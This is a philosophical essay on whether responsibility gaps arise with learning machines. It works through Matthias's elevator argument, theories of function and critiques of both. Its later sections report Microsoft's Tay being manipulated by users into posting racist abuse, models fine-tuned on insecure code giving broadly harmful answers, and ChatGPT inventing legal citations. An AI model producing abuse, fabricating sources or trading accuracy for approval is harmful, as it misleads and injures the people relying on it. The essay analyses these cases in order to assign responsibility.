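# Engineering responsibility and learning machines: does assigning responsibility by function still work?

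## How responsibility for machines is usually assigned

When a machine injures someone or damages property, people usually assign responsibility by asking whether the machine worked as its manufacturer said it would. If it did, the operator is responsible; otherwise, the manufacturer is. This scheme is called the functional framework, and most people apply it to cars and kitchen appliances without noticing.

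In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the framework fails for "learning automata", machines that learn their rules of behaviour. He reasoned that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so holding either responsible would be unjust. His argument has since become a standard topic in the ethics of technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* (revised July 2026), machine learning has revived an older debate about whether anyone controls technology well enough to be responsible for it.

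### The manual and the candle

In Matthias's account, an operator accepts responsibility for the consequences of running a machine by using it as the manufacturer specified. If the machine departs from its specification, it has a construction flaw, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Both rules rest on the principle that people are responsible only for what they control.

The manufacturer uses the operating manual to describe how the device will act and react in normal operation. Until the buyer reads it, only the manufacturer can foresee what the device will do. Afterwards the buyer knows what each lever does and can decide what to bring about with it. In this sense, the manufacturer uses the manual to hand over control to the buyer, along with responsibility.

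Some artefacts have no written manual. Matthias's example is a candle, which nearly everyone in a given society knows how to use, and they also know what it may do while it burns. If a man uses a candle in the ordinary way and burns down his house, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode and the user therefore had less control than he was entitled to expect.

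The scheme also allows for cases where nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and there is no one else to blame, so society absorbs the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. A harm therefore creates a responsibility gap only if it calls for someone to be responsible and there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

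### What a function is

A group of philosophers, many of them at the Dutch technical universities, has worked out what it means for an artefact to have a function. They start from the "dual nature" of technical artefacts. Kroes (2001) explains in *Technical Functions as Dispositions* that an artefact is a physical object, subject to the laws of physics, that also has a purpose. Its physical and functional descriptions cannot be derived from each other. A complete physical description of a car would not reveal that it is for driving, and a person may know that a television turns a signal into pictures without knowing what is inside. Kroes therefore calls the functional description a "black box".

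A machine's function sets a standard for what the machine ought to do. Kroes illustrates this by comparing a copying machine with a lump of sugar. If a lump of some material does not dissolve in water, it is not soluble, and it makes no sense to say that it malfunctioned. A copying machine with a paper jam is still a copying machine, but it is out of order because it does not do what it ought to do. Philosophers call "malfunction" a normative word for this reason. Nobody can establish a malfunction by examining the machine alone, because one also needs to know what its designers or users intended.

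De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, considers why a driver can say that a car ought to start when it fails to do so after a year of reliable service. The driver could have said the same on the first day, with no experience of the car, because competent engineers designed it to provide transport and the law gives buyers claims against them. Suppose the same driver has got used to lulling a child to sleep with the drone of the engine. If the child stays awake one night, the complaint that the car ought to have worked carries much less weight, because nobody designed it for that.

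Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas turned these ideas into a theory, which they call ICE because it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function. Its basic notion is the use plan, a series of considered actions by which someone reaches a goal with the help of objects. Making coffee is one: put water in the pot, fill the filter with grounds, and so on. A function is a capacity that such a plan relies on. In the version that Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give, a person justifiably ascribes to an object *x* the capacity to do Φ as its function, relative to a use plan *p* and a body of evidence *A*, if and only if:

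- (I) the person believes that *x* has the capacity to do Φ, and that *p* reaches its goal partly because of this capacity;
- (C) the person can justify both beliefs on the basis of *A*;
- (E) the person has communicated *p* to others and testified to these beliefs, or has received *p* along with testimony that the designer holds them.

The first clause concerns beliefs, which may be false. The second rules out wishful thinking. In De Ridder's example, a designer who intends a heap of matchsticks to be a spacecraft has not made one. What counts as enough evidence depends on the person. A first-time user may rely on the words on the packaging, while an engineer will normally have a scientific explanation and results from prototypes. The third clause ties a function to a history of communication, which distinguishes a car's function of carrying people from the noise and exhaust it produces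 just as reliably. An earlier wording, from 2004, was more explicit about the designers' role. It required them to have selected the object for the relevant capacity and to have intentionally communicated the plan to others.

The theory allows for malfunction because justified beliefs can be false. De Ridder imagines a telephone from which a practical joker has removed the microphone. An owner who does not know this is still justified in ascribing the usual function to the telephone. Once the owner finds out, they no longer believe that it can transmit speech, so the theory's first clause is not met. De Ridder therefore revises the clause so that the owner need only believe that the object has *or should have* the capacity.

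Communicating a use plan is much the same as supplying Matthias's manual. Houkes and Vermaas regard designing primarily as constructing and communicating such a plan. They call use "proper" when it follows a plan with social standing, typically because recognised designers devised it. This lets the functional framework distinguish misuse from malfunction, and it also shows how much an operator takes on trust.

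### Harm from a machine that works

In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) objected that these philosophers reduce everything people intend for an artefact to its function. One of his examples is the Tricho System, a hair remover that a Dr Geyser developed in the 1920s. Clients received a four-minute dose of X-rays to the face, often once a week for several months. The treatment removed the hair but also caused radiation dermatitis and skin cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned the device in the 1940s.

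Applied mechanically, the functional framework makes whoever ran the machine responsible for the cancers, since the machine removed hair as promised. Few people would accept that as the whole answer. Vaesen argues that this is because people expect an artefact to do certain things and also not to do others, such as harming its users or interfering with other equipment.

A defender of functions could reply that the real function was safe hair removal. Vaesen answers that the Tricho System and a modern razor would then have different functions, each would be good at its own, and there would be no grounds for calling the razor better. Besides, there is no end to the things a shaver must not do, such as electrocute someone or be as loud as an aeroplane, and a description that tried to include them all would be useless.

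The second answer is stronger than the first. It seems natural to say that the Tricho System's function was safe hair removal, which it could not perform. Vaesen mentions this possibility only briefly. Use plans also help a little, since a hair removal plan that causes skin cancer is a poor one. But a use plan serves the user's goals, and a machine can also hurt people who are not using it. The problem of the endless list remains, because a specification has to cover more than the function and no manufacturer can write all of it down. Safety engineers now call a version of this problem "functional insufficiency", a shortfall that can cause harm even when no part is faulty.

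### Senses of responsibility

"Answering for" a harm can mean several things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one. Their test is whether something was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In a house fire such a set might contain a candle, a curtain and a draught.
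- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a safety engineer's duty to trace the causes of an accident.
- Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Under the law of negligence, the defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Under strict liability the claimant does not have to prove fault.
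- Moral responsibility has two levels. An event is *attributable* to people if they brought it about voluntarily and could have foreseen it, and it is then fair to ask for their reasons. They are *accountable*, and deserve blame, if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

Porter and colleagues stress that causing a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability and for moral responsibility. They also hold that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot have duties or bear blame.

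A related distinction in the debate about learning machines is between culpability, which is deserving blame for a wrong, and answerability, which is owing others an explanation or justification, whether or not one is to blame. Matthias begins with much the same distinction. He says that judging people responsible means either expecting them to explain their intentions and beliefs or thinking them fit targets for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. In a footnote, he decides to treat moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument.

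This simplification leaves out the differences between kinds of responsibility. In the exploding candle example, the manufacturer may have to pay for the house under strict liability even if it took every reasonable precaution, and it surely owes the customer an explanation of what went wrong. Whether anybody at the factory deserves blame depends on whether somebody was careless. One can use the functional framework to find the party to turn to, but not to determine whether that party owes money, an explanation or an apology.

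### Control and knowledge

Blame has the strictest requirements. Philosophers usually name two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition is that the person had enough control or freedom in acting. The knowledge condition is that the person knew enough to be properly held accountable for the action and its consequences. In Matthias's version, responsible agents know the particular facts of the action, decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives.

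A person can be responsible without having full control or full knowledge. Matthias allows that an operator with less control bears less responsibility. Porter and colleagues ask what a person could reasonably have foreseen, so a manufacturer that skipped an obvious test cannot use its ignorance of the result as an excuse.

Both conditions caused problems long before machines could learn. Employers and markets restrict what individual engineers can do, the effects of a design are hard to predict, and a long chain of research and development separates any one engineer from the eventual harm. Philosophers speak of the "problem of many hands" when knowledge and control are spread among many people, a term Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980 in writing about public officials. The philosopher Michael Davis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in its entry on technology, maintains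 that individual engineers can and do take responsibility despite these difficulties. The functional framework avoids the problem by treating "the manufacturer" as a single party. This works well for compensation, since a company can pay, but less well for blame, even when the product is as simple as a candle.

### What a learning system is

A programmer writes every instruction in a conventional program. Others can read and check the instructions, and when the program goes wrong, the programmer can find and correct the mistake.

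Nobody writes the rules of a neural network in this way. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum. With three inputs, the output is

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃).

The outputs of one layer become the inputs to the next. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, compare its output with the output they want, and use an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. They repeat this many times. Everything the network has learned is stored in the final weights. This way, engineers can build a machine that reads distorted characters even though none of them could write down a rule for doing so.

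For responsibility, the important distinction is whether a learning system's weights change after release. Engineers freeze the weights of some systems before release, so the model in use is the one they tested. Other systems keep changing their weights during use, so last month's test results no longer describe them exactly. Matthias associates this continued learning with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to how well they turn out. When a system does this during use, errors are part of the method and not just a sign of bad engineering. But engineers can also use reinforcement learning in the laboratory and freeze the weights before release.

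Opacity is a separate property. Older "expert systems" store their knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer can read and correct even when the system learns by adding new ones. A network has no such list of rules, so engineers can feed it test inputs and observe its outputs, but they cannot look up what it has learned or, which Matthias considers more important, what it has failed to learn. Since he wrote in 2004, researchers have found ways to interpret parts of trained networks, so opacity is better understood as a matter of degree.

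Users have always relied on machines they do not understand. The driver in De Ridder's example does not need to know how the engine works, because engineers do. When a network is opaque, its engineers are in a position more like the driver's and have to rely heavily on tests. The machine still has a function, because the second clause of the ICE theory requires only evidence, and test results are evidence. However, they are weaker evidence about situations that nobody tested, and accidents often happen in those situations.

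A machine that learns can still have a specification. Porter and colleagues call machine-learning systems "under-specified", meaning that the systems reach their goals without explicit instructions. But a manufacturer can state what the machine will do and how reliably, even if training determines how the machine does it.

### What the framework depends on

The functional framework needs four things to give a just answer. First, someone must have specified, before the harm occurs, what the machine will do and under which conditions. Common knowledge provides this specification for candles, but not for a new kind of machine. Second, there must be a test for malfunction that compares what the machine did with what was specified. An explosion is easy to classify, but a doubtful diagnosis or a clumsy manoeuvre may not be, especially if experts disagree about what the right output would have been.

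Responsibility also requires knowledge. The operator must be able to foresee, from the manual or from experience, roughly what will happen when the machine runs, and the manufacturer must know how it will behave or be able to find out. The last requirement is control, because foresight is of little use to an operator who cannot stop the machine in time, or to an engineer who cannot change the machine's design or delay its sale.

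The specification and the test for malfunction determine whether to turn to the operator or the manufacturer, but whether that party deserves blame depends on its knowledge and control. A machine may violate a clear specification in a way that no reasonable manufacturer could have foreseen, and compensation may then be due even though nobody is to blame.

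## The learning elevator and the argument for a responsibility gap

By the early 2000s some high-rise office buildings had elevators that learned. Their software analysed the building's traffic, typically with neural networks and reinforcement learning, to keep waiting and travelling times short. Matthias imagines that one of these elevators leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes a considerable financial loss.

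The manufacturer can point out that after installation the elevator changed its own program's parameters to suit the building, so nobody at the factory could predict or prevent what it did that day. There may even be a mathematical proof that the software will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but such a proof does not rule out bad decisions along the way. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this wait. He allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He does not discuss the building's owner, who presumably knew even less about the software.

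### An elevator that meets its target

The case is awkward for the functional framework because the elevator may have done exactly what its specification promised. Suppose the manufacturer promises an average wait of at most 35 seconds, and the usual average is 30. One wait of 30 minutes is 1,800 seconds. Spread over 10,000 trips, it adds

1,800 s ÷ 10,000 = 0.18 s

to the average, which is still far below 35 seconds. By this specification there was no malfunction, so the owner of the building is responsible, although the owner did nothing except switch the elevator on.

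Matthias dismisses statistical guarantees in a footnote because they do not rule out any particular error. But a specification can set a limit that applies to every case. If the manufacturer had also promised that nobody would wait longer than five minutes, the same half-hour wait would be a malfunction, and the manufacturer would have to answer for it. Engineers could keep most such promises without understanding the network. For example, they could add a timer that overrides the learned program and sends the nearest working car to any call older than three minutes. Part of the problem in the elevator case is therefore that somebody left such a limit out of the specification.

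The need for a responsible person varies across Matthias's other cases. He returns to the Mars vehicle, but this version learns by storing a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that looks like the hard stretches. When it falls into a hole, the operator can say that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. This may all be true, but nobody was hurt, and society can absorb the loss just as it did when a technician was steering.

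A more serious example involves AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Matthias supposes that an advanced version discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible, and leaves the question open. The question needs an answer when a child is injured, but the accident is also easier to foresee than the executive's wait, since any toy maker should expect that a robot that moves by itself and changes its gait may run into a child.

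### How programmers lose control

Matthias thinks these machines developed gradually from conventional programs. Their programmers could find and fix every error, so it was fair to hold them responsible for whatever went wrong.

With logic programs, programmers lost some of this control. The programmer supplies facts and rules, and a separate system searches for conclusions in an order that the programmer may not know. Matthias does not consider this a big problem, because people can still read and correct the facts and rules. Programmers can't read and correct a neural network in this way, so they have to rely on tests. If the network keeps learning during use, even the tests are unreliable.

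Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, the computer starts with many random sequences of "left" and "right". It deletes those that run into walls too often or get nowhere, recombines the successful ones, and repeats this until some sequence leads to the exit. Here the programmer still decides what the symbols mean. In genetic programming, programs themselves evolve, so there is a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product. Autonomous agents, such as web crawlers and space vehicles, act far from their creators, who may learn of a fault only much later.

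According to Matthias, the control that programmers lose passes to the machine and its environment, including everyone who uses it. This is accurate about the details of execution, but he says little about the control that programmers keep. Somebody decides which sequences survive in the maze, and somebody decides that the elevator should minimise the average wait rather than the longest. These decisions affect the machine's behaviour more than any single line of code.

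He also argues that human operators often cannot supervise such machines. They may lack the necessary expertise, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, or the machine may have to handle too many variables too quickly, as when it controls 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. No human could dispatch all those elevators in real time, but a person at a desk could notice a call that had gone unanswered for half an hour.

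### Why learning involves mistakes

Matthias argues that errors in reinforcement learning are a precondition of learning, not a product flaw. He concludes that reinforcement learning does not fit the traditional view that technology works without errors if engineers do their job, and that any error is the programmer's.

A simplified elevator shows why. For each move it could make in a given situation, the software keeps an estimate of the resulting wait. After trying a move, it adjusts the estimate by

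new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (observed wait − old estimate),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The software cannot discover that an unfamiliar move is better without sometimes trying it, and some of these trials will turn out badly. If it tries an unfamiliar move once in every 100 decisions, it will do so about 100 times in 10,000.

Mistakes also occur because circumstances change. Matthias imagines a week-long conference on the 34th floor, during which the elevators learn to park there. Suppose parking there leads to waits of 20 seconds during the conference and 60 seconds afterwards, while the best alternative always takes 40, and *α* is 0.1. When the conference ends, the estimate for parking on the 34th floor rises from 20 to 24 seconds, then to 27.6. It exceeds 40 only after seven bad decisions, and the software then starts parking the elevators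 elsewhere.

Matthias is right that a machine that learns during use must make some decisions that are worse than the best available, but those mistakes need not be harmful. Designers can limit what the machine may try, for instance by letting a robot dog experiment with new gaits only at walking speed, or they can let the machine make its mistakes in a simulation. A 30-minute wait is many times longer than any wait the elevator needed to try in order to learn.

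### The argument in steps

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, reconstructed Matthias's argument in four steps. A slightly longer version brings out what he takes for granted:

1. The people who make, program and operate a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in normal operation.
2. If they cannot predict this, they do not have enough control over the harm it causes.
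3. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they had enough control over.
4. There is no one else, including the machine, whom it would be just to hold responsible.
5. Some of the harm calls for somebody to be responsible.
6. Therefore, some of the harm leaves a responsibility gap.

Matthias adds that society cannot avoid the gap by doing without learning machines, because simple programs cannot handle tasks like planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. This is plausible for a vehicle on Mars but much less so for elevators, which carried people for a long time without learning.

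Few philosophers think today's machines are suitable candidates for blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives the usual reason, that blaming or punishing something is pointless if doing so cannot affect it. The fifth step is true of the injured child but doubtful for the Mars vehicle. Most of the debate has been about prediction and control.

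### What people can predict

Marino and Tamburrini agree that manufacturers cannot predict exactly what a learning robot will do. They trace this to the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Engineers normally test a trained system on examples it did not see in training. If it does well, they infer it will do well in general, but this assumes the examples were representative. A system may instead "overfit", fitting its training examples at the expense of other cases. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment on five tasks with noisy data in which overfitting lowered the accuracy of one learning method by 10 to 25% on most problems. Even PAC learning, a mathematical theory that can guarantee a small probability of large error, does not limit how disastrous the rare failures will be.

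However, a manufacturer can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing each instance of it. The elevator's manufacturer could not know that this executive would be stranded on this day, but it could know that software trained to shorten the average wait will sometimes make one person wait a very long time. The Cambridge chapter makes the same point about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Their users do not know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, that a car may hit a cyclist and that a weapon may kill civilians.

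Machines that do not learn can be just as unpredictable. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, describe a program that buys shares in the best company on the market and breaks ties with a random number generated from the computer's clock. Without knowing exactly when the generator started, even the designer cannot predict which shares the program will buy. They conclude that unpredictability is a lack of information on the human side, which can have several causes. It would be strange if the designer could escape responsibility for the purchases by pointing to the random numbers, since the designer chose to use them.

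Opacity makes prediction harder, though less so than when Matthias wrote in 2004. By 2026 researchers could say what many of the individual units in a language model respond to, and they could sometimes follow the steps that led to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and they found internal activity that represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the activity was a cause of the answer. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

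Nobody can yet list everything a large network has learned, or find out by inspection what it has failed to learn. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) similarly points out that researchers can describe a language model's general tendencies but cannot easily say why it produced a particular word. Eric Horvitz and Robert West warned in *Science* that people may be running out of time to keep AI intelligible, as Pettersen reports in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026).

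Better methods of interpretation would mostly help explain the elevator's behaviour after the event. If the software kept a log of the calls it received and the estimates it compared, engineers could probably explain the half-hour wait, and the manufacturer would then owe the executive that explanation. Predicting the wait would have been harder, because anything engineers find out about the network goes out of date as the network learns. Matthias himself notes that people cannot look into each other's heads either, so they use examinations and psychological tests. An employer who hires a driver without asking for a licence is not excused by being unable to see into the driver's mind.

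### Responsibility without control

Marino and Tamburrini's main objection is to the third step, which they call the "control requirement". They accept that philosophers usually endorse it for moral responsibility, but say Matthias overstretches it by applying it to every case in which justice calls for someone to be responsible. Parents sometimes answer for damage their children cause, pet owners answer for their animals, and factory owners answer for damage their workers cause. Under an old legal maxim, *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, whoever takes the profits also bears the burdens, so producers answer for harm to consumers. In such cases, society decides which kinds of damage it can accept and how to distribute the compensation, and nobody has to establish a clear chain of causes first.

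This closes the legal gap, or at least shows that legislators know how to close it, but it leaves the moral gap open. Marino and Tamburrini acknowledge that the alleged gap concerns moral responsibility, and they respond by moving to a different concept of responsibility. A court could order the manufacturer to pay for the executive's missed meeting without deciding whether anybody deserves blame. Still, their reply is effective against Matthias, who chose to discuss moral and legal responsibility together and warned that the gap threatens the foundation of legal liability.

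They mention parents who fail to provide adequate education, care and surveillance, but this example also supports a stronger conclusion than the one they draw. Such parents did not control the stone that went through the window, but they did control how they supervised the child, and it seems right to blame them. A factory owner who pays for a careful worker's accident may have done nothing wrong. The parents are therefore a better model for blame, and the factory owner is a better model for compensation.

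*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* extends the objection to cover blame. A woman who knows she has epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car during the seizure, but most people would hold her responsible. The chapter explains this with three conditions that it treats as sufficient for moral responsibility: she was a cause of the injury, she was able to weigh the risk and decide, and she knew enough about the risk. People who choose to use a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon also meet these conditions, even if they can no longer influence what the machine does.

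The driver did control whether to drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for reasoning that follows responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice like this one. The example therefore shows that control can come before the harm, not that responsibility requires no control. Matthias could accept this, since he only requires control "in a suitable sense". But he would then have to explain why the manufacturer did not have suitable control when it decided to sell a learning elevator without a limit on waiting times.

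Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the risk at the earlier time, and the chapter concedes that a gap may remain when the consequences are unforeseeable. This gap is much narrower than the one Matthias describes, because it covers only kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, not the many cases in which people knew what might happen but not when. The chapter also argues that a gap need not be a disaster, because engineers can repair the program to prevent a repetition, and a funeral can honour a victim even if there is no culprit. That may be so, but relatives usually also want to know why the victim died.

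Part of this disagreement is about responsibility in general, not machines. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect it to a dispute that goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson's 1962 work. On one view, whether people are responsible depends on facts about them, such as how much control they had, and others should hold them responsible only if they are. On Strawson's view, the practice of holding people responsible comes first and determines who is responsible. In the literature they examined, Oimann and Tollon found nobody who believed in a gap and also shared Strawson's view. This is unsurprising, because if control is a fact independent of any practice, its absence can leave a gap, whereas a practice can change to cover new cases.

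### The choices behind the machine

Other critics object that Matthias writes as if learning machines were bound to spread and society could only react to them. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that this view rests on false assumptions about responsibility and about how technology develops. Most of the machines in question do not exist yet, and visions of the future attract money and researchers who help make them real. People therefore choose whether to build a machine for which no human can answer, and they can also develop new practices of responsibility for such machines. Johnson cites Nagenborg and colleagues, who argued in 2008 that being an engineer includes answering for dangerous products, even those the engineer cannot control.

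Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later introduced the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the tendency to overlook the people involved at every stage of designing and using an AI system. In their share-buying example, the designers could have made the program break ties between companies by asking its user, picking the older company, or picking the first in the alphabet. If they let it decide at random, the user loses control because the designers chose to take it away. The elevator's designers likewise chose its goal and set no maximum wait, and the building's owner chose to have nobody watch for unanswered calls.

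Johnson's argument makes it hard to believe that learning as such produces a gap, but it does not guarantee that someone is to blame in each case. Many people may each have made a small, reasonable choice, and together those choices may still have left a child with a broken arm. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap reduces to this familiar problem of many hands, together with questions about how groups act. Matthias also seems to have become more interested in the people behind the machines. According to The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

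### A proposed impossibility theorem

A recent attempt to prove that gaps are unavoidable uses mathematics. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider groups of humans and AI agents that influence each other. They want to divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, subject to four axioms:

- only participants who had a causal effect on the outcome may have a share;
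- no participant's share may exceed the probability with which that participant could foresee the outcome;
- at least one share must be more than trivial;
- the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes both humans and AI agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy, roughly, by multiplying two numbers, the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and the proportion of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that no participant can then foresee the loop's joint results with a probability above 1 − Λ. If there are *n* participants, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), and this is less than 1 whenever

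Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

Above this threshold, some responsibility belongs to nobody. Similar results exist for groups without AI. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a 2018 proof by Braham and van Hees that certain group decisions can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" of responsibility only if one member dictates the outcome.

None of the three systems that Tibebu and Shemtaga use as examples exceeds the theorem's threshold. In a hospital, two AI programs and a physician form a loop with Λ = 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667 for three participants. A group of share-trading programs comes close, with Λ = 0.621. The third system, which drafts policy, has no feedback loop, so the theorem does not apply to it. Some responsibility, 10%, remains unassigned only after they raise the autonomy of the trading programs to 0.7. Their simulations of 3,000 randomly generated groups agreed with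 the theorem. By their own account, the simulations check only that the model is consistent, not that it describes real systems.

The second axiom is the weakest part of the theorem, because responsibility for taking a risk does not shrink in proportion to the risk. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points it at someone and pulls the trigger, and the victim dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits his share of the responsibility to one sixth. Nobody else did anything, so the remaining five sixths belong to no one. The axioms produce a "gap" in a plain case of murder that involves no AI.

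Another problem is who counts as a participant. The proof relies on outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so everyone outside it has a share of zero. A learning elevator and its passengers form such a loop because each adapts to the other. The manufacturer designed how the elevator responds but is outside the loop, so the passengers would be the only people who could be responsible for the executive's wait.

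The shares may also go to software. In the hospital example, the one physician in the loop can bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so the two programs must bear at least 17.5%. If AI systems cannot bear blame, as Porter and colleagues hold, there is a gap here too, well below the threshold. Finally, courts often hold several people fully liable for the same harm, which is impossible if the shares must add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this legal doctrine and suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals. Their theorem is therefore best understood as a result about one way of dividing responsibility.

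### The gap as a mirage

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues by contrast that there is no responsibility gap. On Sarma's account, a genuine agent treats some limits as absolute and can stop when it is about to cross one. Language models trained on human ratings can do neither, because the training combines all values into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximises its score will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma considers agency all or nothing, so such a system has none and cannot bear responsibility. Sarma concludes that all responsibility stays with designers, deployers and operators, and that the gap is a "mirage" that appears when people credit machines with partial agency.

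The account of language models is open to dispute. Developers use the score during training, but a trained model doesn't look it up when answering a question. It calculates probabilities for the next word and usually picks among the likely ones. The model therefore need not maximise anything, even if its training process did. Sarma also says that observers can establish only the absence of genuine agency, never its presence, which makes the claim difficult to test.

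But even if Sarma is right about machines, the conclusion about people does not follow. Matthias never relied on partial agency. He wrote that the gap concerns the human side of the human-machine relationship, and he argued that the humans lack control. If the machine cannot bear responsibility either, that supports the fourth step of his argument. Closing the gap requires showing that some human meets the conditions for responsibility.

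Sarma's division of duties among designers, deployers and operators is a start, and it suits some cases well. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, after asking ChatGPT whether the decisions were real when they could have looked them up. Other operators have less opportunity to check. Sarma argues that professionals who must approve AI outputs quickly, under quotas, gradually lose the capacity to judge them, and that accountability can then become impossible. The quotas would then have effectively created a responsibility gap.

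## Tay and the insecure-code experiments: behaviour that departed from the intended function

Since Matthias imagined his elevator, real machines have learned things that their makers did not want them to. In 2016 the public taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be abusive within a day. In 2025 researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Both results surprised the developers. Whether developers deserve blame depends on the knowledge condition, that is, whether they knew or should have known what might happen.

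### Tay's first day

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay on Twitter on Wednesday, 23 March 2016 (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Tay had the manner of a young American woman, and its tagline was that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. It developed its conversation by analysing the tweets people sent it and incorporating their language (Future of Life Institute, *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, 2016).

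Within hours Tay was repeating racist and political tweets, and it eventually generated its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It said that the Holocaust was invented and that black people belonged in concentration camps. Microsoft took it offline after less than 24 hours.

On Thursday a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot, but that attackers had exploited a vulnerability. He took full responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March it accidentally released the bot again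 during a test, and Tay began tweeting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Tay also abused people who had not prompted it to. A reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for not saying whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, and Tay replied with a remark about rape. Tay may have learned the remark from the attackers, so the exchange does not disprove the coordinated attack.

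Under the functional framework, Microsoft is responsible for Tay's tweets whether or not they count as a malfunction, because it was both manufacturer and operator. One could argue that Tay never malfunctioned, since it was supposed to pick up people's habits of speech and did, but then Microsoft would be responsible as the operator. The people who taught Tay racial slurs deserve blame too, but Microsoft had invited the public to talk to Tay, not to take charge of it. The framework does not settle whether Microsoft was at fault.

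### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Tay's developers may not have anticipated this particular risk, but should have anticipated that Tay might do something they had not foreseen. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and they say such software always has a vulnerability like Tay's. In 2008 the three had already written that ignorance of a program's later behaviour does not excuse the people who build or deploy it, and that this ignorance is itself an ethical lapse. In 2011 they added that they would prefer such programs to be "boringly predictable".

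This argument is too broad if taken literally. Every learning machine might do something unanticipated, so its developers would be at fault for any harm, however strange. An engineer also cannot work out what to test from the advice to expect the unexpected.

Microsoft filtered Tay's language, so it evidently expected that offensive language might be a problem. It had also designed the bot to imitate strangers and chose to release it on a public network. Anyone who considered these facts together could have predicted that some strangers would teach Tay insults, even without knowing which insults.

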